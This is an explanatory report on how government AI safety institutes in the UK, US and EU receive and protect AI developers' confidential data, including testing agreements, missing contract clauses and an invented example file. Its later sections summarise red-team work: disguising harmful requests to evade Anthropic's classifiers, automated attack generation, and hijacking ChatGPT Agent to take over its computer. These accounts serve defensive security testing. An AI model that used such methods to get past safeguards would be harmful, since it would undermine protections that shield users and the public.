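# Government AI safety institutes as holders of AI developers' confidential data

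## Which government bodies hold AI developers' data, and what is asked of them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The United Kingdom and the United States both launched one in November 2023. The testers need models that are not yet on sale, results of internal tests and sometimes an account of how the company built a model. AI developers share this material with almost nobody else. Each institute is therefore a custodian, meaning a body that holds another party's confidential information and is responsible for how it keeps and uses it. The European Union's custodian is the AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to compel them to hand over material. *Inside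 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) lists other institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. It also reports that in April 2026 the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive, for safety testing, Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public.

Most of what developers hand over is confidential business information, meaning commercial or technical information that a company keeps private, including trade secrets. Classified information is a separate category that governments restrict by law to people with security clearance, on national-security grounds. A single test can involve both, for instance when officials use classified knowledge of a chemical weapon to question a company's unreleased model. Developers usually share confidential information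 for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside party evaluates a model before its public release. For some tests, the developer supplies a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its refusals and filters removed, because these would hide what the model can do.

The agreements take two main forms. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and courts usually cannot enforce it. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a US contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party, with secrecy rules set by statute.

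### The US institute and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate industry. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first agreements, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on safety, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

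Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, and for some months it was unclear whether the institute would survive. In late May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The name in that headline was never used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

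The institute's tasks changed along with its name. The 2023 institute was to advance the science of AI safety. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the center within NIST and its agreements with developers voluntary, but directed its evaluations at "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the center to assess foreign rivals' AI systems and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A developer with European customers might well like that last duty, which also means that the American custodian has instructions to resist some of what the European one may do.

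The next change was closer to a simple renaming. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites and reports, but does not require them to alter existing contracts. By 12 October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the Commerce Department most likely renamed it in the two weeks after the order. The six tasks that NIST lists in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*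 repeat those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center formally belongs to NIST, but its place in government is less settled than that list suggests. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported on 8 November 2026 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two unnamed former officials. By then the center had lost two directors within the year, one fired within days and one who resigned, and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

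The center's budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The center also lacks a firm basis in statute. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by law, giving the body a legal basis and presumably another new name.

### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK AI Safety Institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, after a meeting earlier in 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so unlike an independent regulator it has no separate legal existence. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. ADS, in *UK AI Security Institute established*, described the new emphasis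 as risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the true total is probably higher. DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain current operations. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £60 million is 80 million dollars, which agrees with the Associated Press's one-eighth. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is equal to half of the £240 million already planned for the four years to 2029/30. The American center has had no comparable increase.

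The institute's funding gives it no power over developers, so it cannot order a company to supply or delay a model. Accounts differ on how much companies tell it. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained and created, whereas the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both can be true if companies describe their methods only in general terms. Whether the institute holds files on those methods or has only discussed them matters a good deal for its role as a custodian of internal research figures.

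### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it in its directorate-general for digital policy. That May, the Commission announced plans for more than 140 staff in five units, only one of which dealt with AI safety. The others had tasks such as enforcing the AI Act and supporting European research, so only some of the staff would examine developers' models.

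The office's legal powers set it apart. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts, and can demand technical access to do so, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The duties on these developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

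The power to compel disclosure changes the incentives of the body holding the data as well as those of the developer. A body that depends on voluntary sharing has a strong reason to keep secrets, since a company that feels betrayed can stop cooperating, but this dependence also makes it awkward to criticise the company. The AI Office can risk offending developers because it can compel them to share data, but their lawyers may then provide only what it formally requests.

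### Why developers share, and what they fear

One reason companies volunteer confidential information to governments is that the testing is useful and free. The New York Times described a team at the UK institute that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, extracted hacking tips from it, and passed the results to OpenAI so the company could fix the problems. Governments also know things that companies do not. Scale AI, a data and testing company, has worked with the US institute under a CRADA since February 2025. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy chief said that the company could build good evaluations while the government had expertise across different kinds of risk. The government chose chemistry as the subject of their first joint test.

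Developers also have reputational and commercial reasons to cooperate with the institutes. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Outside findings like these are worth more than a company's own. In the United States, according to NIST's announcements, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Developers that want federal contracts therefore have an interest in good relations with CAISI. Developers also hope to avoid stricter rules. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), led to a framework that is voluntary in form, though heise online joked in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone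 else* that developers were being "voluntold". OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

A developer deciding whether to share its data has to weigh three fears. The first is a leak to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. An institute that tests several companies' unreleased models is a more attractive target than any one of those companies, and its staff often come from the companies it tests and may go back to them. The second fear is that regulators will use the data against the developer. The US center's mandate includes coordination with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, and a company that agreed to a safety test did not necessarily agree to an investigation. The worry is more direct in the EU, where the office that receives the data can use it to justify a fine. The third fear is publication, either deliberately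 in a report that embarrasses the company or accidentally in a report that discloses more than its writers realised.

### Five tests of a custodian

These fears concern only developers. The public also has an interest, because a body that keeps developers' secrets but does nothing with them does not protect the public. Five questions address both concerns.

1. Can the body keep the data secret? This is partly a matter of law (whether a journalist, a court or a legislature can force the data out) and partly one of security (whether somebody can steal it).
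2. Does it use the data only for the agreed purpose? The main danger is onward sharing, which means passing a developer's information from the body that received it to another agency or government.
3. Can its staff understand the data? The UK institute pays up to £145,000 a year below its senior leaders, and many of its people turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.
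4. Is it free to act on what it learns? Acting could mean warning a minister, telling the public, or making a company wait. The UK institute has no regulatory power and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.
5. Will it last? A developer's secrets may stay sensitive for years, and the obligation to protect them has to outlive reorganisations and changes of government.

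The two national institutes already look different on the last question. The British institute has served three prime ministers and changed one word of its name. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to the third, Andy Burnham. The American institute is on its third name, and a single round of cost-cutting nearly removed its budget.

The five tests also conflict with each other. A body that is not allowed to tell anyone what it knows does well on secrecy but badly on freedom to act. Strict limits on the purposes for which an institute can use data may also stop it from alerting the one agency that could respond. No custodian could fully meet all five tests, and which failures are tolerable depends on the data.

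### A sample file

The hardest case is data on AI self-acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. A developer's acceleration data are its internal figures on how far this has gone. Suppose a company called Larkmoor sends a custodian the following file every quarter. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Larkmoor, 2026 (invented figures) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
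|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks led by AI | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Share of new code written by AI | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| Computing power spent on automated research (millions of chip-hours) | 9 | 22 | 53 |

"Led by AI" means that an AI system plans and carries out the task while a person checks the result. A chip-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

The file is very sensitive, even though it is short and contains no model or code. Dividing the chip-hours by the percentage of tasks led by AI gives about 2.2 million per percentage point in all three quarters. A rival would learn from this that Larkmoor can automate more of its research by adding compute in proportion, with no sign yet of diminishing returns. The last column also reveals the scale of the effort, because 53 million chip-hours in a 92-day quarter is about 24,000 chips running day and night. Investors and foreign governments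 would want these numbers before anyone else had them. No amount of testing Larkmoor's models would reveal them, because they describe what the company does with its models.

Larkmoor's figures are also easy to misread. Suppose the company logged 1,000 research tasks in the third quarter and AI led 240 of them, or 24%. If it had separately logged 500 small routine jobs, all run by AI, the count would be 740 out of 1,500, or 49%, though the work was the same. Someone at the custodian has to know enough to ask how Larkmoor counts tasks, and has to ask soon. An official who wants to warn a minister about the jump from 10% to 24% has perhaps a few weeks before the next quarter's figures make it out of date, although a rival could still profit from the third-quarter figures a year later.

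## The testing agreements: what they promise and what they leave out

The terms on which an institute accepts a file like Larkmoor's partly determine whether a rival ever sees it. A good agreement would name the officials who may read the figures, limit how those officials may use them and set a date for deleting them. Without such terms, the developer has to rely on the law and on the institute's wish to keep receiving data. Governments have published enough about the testing agreements to show what the institutes hoped to get from developers, but much less about how the institutes would protect it.

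### The 2024 memoranda

NIST announced its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 but did not publish the text. Neither NIST nor the companies seem to have published it since, though a copy could be in a court file or congressional record. The public therefore knows the memoranda through NIST's summary, a few remarks by the companies, and press commentary that sometimes goes beyond what NIST said.

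According to NIST, each memorandum is a framework for access to "major new models" before and after release, which is weaker than a duty to supply them. The institute and the company also do joint research on measuring a model's abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. NIST did not define "major" or specify how long before release the testers would get a model, so a company that sent one three days before launch would fit this description as well as one that sent it two months before.

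The description also ties access to a model's release. A model that a company builds only for its own researchers has no release date, yet it could greatly speed up the company's research. The memoranda may cover such models, but nothing in NIST's summary suggests that they do.

The companies described the deals in similar terms. SC Media quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcoming "pre-release testing of our future models". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on testing "before widespread deployment". Clark's phrase is looser, because a company can use a model internally or give it to selected customers well before deploying it widely. Neither man mentioned secrecy in these remarks.

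FedScoop said the memoranda went deeper than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review the models. That follows directly from NIST's summary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California bill of the time that included penalties for companies that broke it. NIST had not mentioned penalties, so TechRepublic was inferring their absence from the type of document. The inference is probably sound, since the Commerce Department later described the center's agreements as voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic may still have had binding protection for the models they handed over, because a company can sign an enforceable non-disclosure agreement alongside an unenforceable memorandum, and their lawyers had good reason to ask for one.

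The plan to give feedback together with the UK institute led to joint security work. In September 2025 NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and the UK institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in the companies' systems, and that both companies had published accounts of the resulting fixes. The arrangement had continued through a change of president and the American institute's change of name. For a developer, an agreement with the American institute may in practice be an agreement with two governments. NIST did not state whether either institute needs the company's consent before it passes findings to the other.

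By September 2026 the US and UK governments no longer agreed about which of them should examine new models first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them. The 2024 summary does not set the order in which governments see a model.

### The 2026 agreements and the deleted announcement

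On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is short but contains more that would interest a developer's lawyer than the 2024 announcement did. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after release, and research. Evaluators "from across government" may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

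NIST gave the agreements three purposes: sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and making sure that the government understands AI capabilities and the state of international competition in AI. The last of these would cover most of what an official might want to do with Larkmoor's file. If someone at CAISI put the jump from 10% to 24% into a briefing on whether the United States is ahead of China, the briefing would fall within the stated purposes, even if Larkmoor thought it was helping with a safety test. This breadth also benefits the public, because it lets the center use the figure to warn somebody.

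NIST added that the parties had drafted the agreements with enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility benefits the center, which can bring in another agency without going back to the developer if the agreement describes the permitted recipients loosely. NIST also did not specify the agreements' legal form in the announcement. It had called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding but called these simply "agreements". The form matters because a developer's statutory protection depends on whether it signed a CRADA or something weaker.

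Microsoft's own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, also covers a new agreement with the UK institute. In the United States, the company and NIST are to develop better methods of adversarial testing (deliberately provoking a system into misbehaving) and build shared datasets and procedures. In Britain, the work covers dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft explained at length why governments' expertise is valuable to it, but not how either government would protect the information it received. A promise to protect "Microsoft's information" would also not settle who may see a dataset that Microsoft and NIST build together.

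In the May announcement, NIST also wrote that the parties had renegotiated "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Lutnick's directions to the center and the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. It did not name the companies, but MeriTalk identified the partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. US authorities did not specify what had changed, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. The 2024 summary may therefore not match the two companies' current terms, which may or may not be binding.

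Anthropic had particular reason to care about the new terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic was giving CAISI early access to its models while in dispute with the Pentagon, with which CAISI coordinates. A clause limiting who may receive test results, and for what purpose, would matter a great deal to the company, but NIST's announcement does not show whether it obtained one.

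The announcement stayed online for less than a week. On 11 May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions about the removal, and the three companies made no public statement. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the government had cancelled the programme. Tom's Hardware had noted that, a day before the announcement, reports emerged that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Officials may not have wanted a page about voluntary testing to pre-empt that decision, but this is only a guess based on the timing.

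A copy stored on 5 May preserves the page's wording. Removing a web page would not normally change a signed agreement, so the developers were probably unaffected, but the public lost the main official description of who may test the models and why.

### The British memoranda

The UK government has published its memoranda with developers in full. Four of them, all from 2025, are between DSIT and companies that build large AI models.

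The earliest is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 13 February. Most of it concerns public services, science and the economy. In the one paragraph on the institute, the two sides undertake to continue their research on what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian developer, is more tentative. Under it, cooperation with the institute "may include" research on similar subjects.

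The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and goes a little further. It mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute and possible work to deepen knowledge "across government" about models' capabilities and risks. If Larkmoor had signed this text and the institute then forwarded its quarterly file to the Treasury, Larkmoor could not point to a sentence that the institute had disregarded, because the document anticipates such sharing.

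Of these agreements, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) comes closest to Larkmoor's case. It gives the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models and provides for more exchange of technical information, including on "indicators of accelerating AI progress". The three earlier texts have no equivalent phrase. The memorandum doesn't define these indicators, so Google DeepMind can choose to share anything from benchmark scores, which companies publish anyway, to internal figures like those in Larkmoor's table.

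All four memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none affects any binding agreement between the parties. That wording suggests that enforceable secrecy terms may exist elsewhere, although it could also be boilerplate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces another memorandum, on research, but does not include its text. This memorandum provides for shared access to data, joint publications and joint work. One of the first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

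Only the Google DeepMind memorandum has a clause on handling data. It requires the parties to comply with privacy law and bars them from processing personal data without a separate agreement. Privacy law protects the people whom data describe, and Larkmoor's table describes nobody, so the clause would not protect it. The memorandum is also the only one with a fixed term, of 36 months, which ends around December 2028. Figures that Google DeepMind shared in the last month could remain valuable to a rival long after that, and the memorandum has no provision for what happens to them.

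Critics in Britain have worried mostly about government data reaching AI companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" and wanted guarantees about data security (Computing, *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*). When an MP asked what would protect the public's data, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the memorandum was non-binding and gave OpenAI no access to public data (Parallel Parliament, *OpenAI*, 2025). This reassures the public because the memorandum gives OpenAI no rights, but with no binding commitments or secrecy terms, it also doesn't oblige the government to protect OpenAI's confidential data.

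The published agreements show what the companies offered the institute, but the government does not disclose whether they delivered it. In January 2026 another MP noted that the institute had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether it had received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta on the same basis. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This discretion may well be why companies are willing to send models early.

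### The CRADA as an alternative

A CRADA offers a developer more than a memorandum does, because its secrecy rules come from a statute. NIST had this form ready before it signed its first memoranda. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join a research consortium attached to its new safety institute. According to the Federal Register (2023), applicants would send a letter of interest, and those NIST accepted would sign a consortium CRADA using a NIST template. The group is now called the NIST AI Consortium, and its members must still sign a CRADA. Any organisation may apply if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models.

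This openness makes a consortium a risky place to share secrets, because the other members may include the developer's rivals. The statute restrains the government, so any duties the members owe one another must come from the contract. Before sharing anything sensitive under a group CRADA, a company should check the agreement for rules on marking, use, disclosure and termination.

Marking rules determine which information counts as secret. If the contract protects only documents with a confidentiality label, it doesn't protect the 24% figure when Larkmoor's head of research mentions it on a call. Many secrecy agreements solve this by letting the speaker confirm the disclosure in writing within a set number of days.

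A use rule limits what a recipient may do with information it legitimately holds, and is hard to enforce against a competitor. An engineer at a rival company who learned that Larkmoor's automated research grows in proportion to its computing power could not forget this when the rival planned its own budget, and nobody could prove that the knowledge had influenced the plan.

Disclosure rules cover who else may see the material, such as contractors, and what happens when a court demands it. The company needs a warning before any forced disclosure so that it has time to object. Termination rules determine whether the duty of secrecy continues after a member leaves. Without a clause extending that duty, a member could argue that it was free to disclose the material as soon as it left.

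A developer can get a CRADA without joining a group. CAISI has signed them with single partners, including Scale AI. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced another, with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing securely across organisational boundaries. Such software could eventually reduce the need for trust if it let an institute test a model without taking possession of it. For now, a developer negotiating with the center has good reason to ask for a one-to-one CRADA instead of a memorandum, and to ask why if the center refuses.

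### What private evaluators have negotiated

The most open bargaining over publication has been between AI companies and private evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

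The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. Remedies under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would be awkward for a government institute, whose value lies partly in testing several companies' models and comparing them.

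Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic set out on 15 October for METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Newer evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

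The right to question a redaction lets an evaluator object publicly, but not publish the redacted information. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish that AI led 24% of Larkmoor's research tasks, up from 10% a quarter earlier, and Larkmoor redacts both numbers as trade secrets. The evaluator can still publish that AI leads a growing share of the company's research, and add that it considers the missing numbers important for judging the risk. Readers would know that something was wrong, but a minister deciding whether to act would still need the numbers.

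### A clause checklist

A sound agreement between a developer and an institute needs at least seven clauses. The table compares each with the nearest wording in the four British memoranda and in NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026. It also includes the METR terms for the clause on publication.

| Clause | What it should settle | Nearest public wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the institute may use the data for | Present but broad. NIST lists product improvement and the government's understanding of AI and of foreign competition; the British texts mention research on capabilities and risks. |
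| Marking | How the developer identifies secret material, including things said aloud | None |
| Permitted recipients | Which people and agencies may see the data | Loose. NIST allows evaluators from across government; the British text with OpenAI refers to knowledge across government. |
| Retention and deletion | How long the institute keeps the data, and who confirms deletion | None |
| Breach notice | How soon the institute must report a leak to the developer | None for trade secrets. The British text with Google DeepMind applies privacy law to shared data. |
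| Publication rights | Who decides what the institute publishes, and who may redact | None in the government texts. Anthropic's terms for METR, as Reuters reported them, bar a veto and allow narrow redactions. |
| Exit | How either side can leave, and what happens to data already shared | Partial. The British text with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months; it has no rule for the data afterwards. |

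Unpublished agreements may well contain the missing clauses, and a developer about to sign can ask for them. Outsiders judging an institute cannot give it credit for terms they have not seen.

It is harder to decide how long to keep acceleration data than how long to keep a model, which a tester can delete when the test is over. Larkmoor's 24% means little without the earlier 4% and 10%, so a custodian that deleted every file after three months would never see a trend. One compromise would be to delete the chip-hours after a year and keep the percentages for longer. The percentages would still show how fast automation had grown, but a thief could no longer work out how much computing power the growth had required.

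A breach clause should cover commercial figures by name, because the UK's data-protection rules require quick reporting only for personal data. Under those rules, an organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a personal-data breach that puts people at risk. If someone stole a file that held both a staff list and Larkmoor's chip-hours, the deadline would apply only because of the staff list. Larkmoor should hear about the chip-hours within the same 72 hours, since it may need to warn its investors or change its plans before a competitor acts on the figures.

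These agreements are voluntary, so if Larkmoor lost confidence in the institute in October, it could stop sending files at once. But the institute would still have the figures for January to September, and a memorandum like the British ones would give Larkmoor no right to get them back or have them destroyed.

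## What the institutes receive

The missing clauses matter more when the developer hands over more sensitive data. A leaked test score might embarrass a company briefly, but a thief who stole its model files would have the company's main product. The table lists eight kinds of data, roughly from least to most sensitive, with the public evidence that the American or British institute has received each.

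| Kind of data | What a leak would give away | Public evidence of receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface: the tester sends prompts to the model and reads the replies | How capable an unreleased model is, and use of it until the developer closes the account | Both institutes |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Help with dangerous tasks that the public version would refuse | Both institutes |
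| Reasoning traces: the text a model writes on its way to an answer | Material for training an imitation, or the way a safety monitor reaches its decisions | UK institute, for OpenAI's safety monitors |
| Safeguard designs | A guide to getting past the protections on a product in public use | Both institutes |
| Training details: data, methods and computing power | A recipe that a rival could follow | Conflicting accounts for the UK institute |
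| Model weights: the numbers that make up a trained model | A working copy that the thief can run and alter in private | Not mentioned in NIST's or the companies' accounts |
| Internal deployment records: logs of a developer's own use of its models | Unpublished code, research plans and undisclosed incidents | UK institute has tested companies' internal monitors, which may not have involved logs |
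| Acceleration data | How fast the developer is automating its research, and at what cost | A British memorandum provides for sharing related "indicators" |

The last three rows are hard to rank. Stolen weights would probably do the most immediate harm, because the thief could use the model for anything. Many developers would put them at the bottom. But weights lose much of their commercial value once the company has a better model, whereas internal records and acceleration data show how the company is building that model.

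### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release. One was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched on 22 October. The institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and interpretation and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch.

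Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a prompt, ran the model's proposed command in an isolated environment, and returned the result, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of time. An ordinary interface is enough for this kind of testing. The staff first ran each evaluation on practice tasks, fixed any faults they found in their own setup, and then ran the full set.

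For biology, the American testers used questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Anthropic's model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables in scientific papers. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The British institute held its own biology findings on the model but did not publish them.

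Neither institute disclosed how long the testing lasted, beyond calling it a limited period. NIST announced its agreement with Anthropic 54 days before the launch, so the American testers probably had less than eight weeks, including the time they spent fixing their own software.

The other model was OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. This version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. They made no claim about how other versions of o1 would perform.

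o1 outperformed the other models in the American institute's hacking tests but not in the British institute's. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges. It solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which were its own. o1 solved 79% of those at the level of a technical non-expert, compared with 90% for the best other model, and both solved 46% at the next level up.

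Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American networks, also read transcripts of o1's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, acknowledged the institutes' tests but left out the results, which the institutes published about two weeks later.

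### Safeguard testing in 2025

The following year, both companies let the institutes examine their defences much more closely. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release, and were in daily contact with the company at critical times.

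Anthropic supplied prototypes of the filters before putting them into use, and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also supplied details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on which requests to block. The testers could see the scores the filters gave each request. Anyone who stole all of this would have had detailed guidance for attacking Anthropic's products.

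The government testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and built a system that automatically improved its attacks. One fault they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that fault. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, but it was unflattering to admit that outsiders had defeated its defences in so many ways.

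According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. Early access helped the team understand the system, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had released in July. It found two new flaws and at first believed that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and this attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

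The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning traces of the AI monitors that check for dangerous content. It also switched off some protections so that the institute's testers could examine others, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

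The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It was still possible to find an attack that worked across the whole system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary attacker.

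### What the 2026 record shows

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations before and after release, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. Developers frequently supplied these models with reduced or no safeguards, a practice that had been notable in 2025 but was now routine. NIST did not name the models or say whether the total included Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, which CAISI had also examined, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testing DeepSeek requires no confidential data because anyone can download its weights.

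The British government told Parliament in April that its institute had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament. The American institute's figure is higher, but it counts evaluations rather than models, so that institute has not necessarily seen more. If a developer sent three versions of one model, an institute could count one model or three evaluations.

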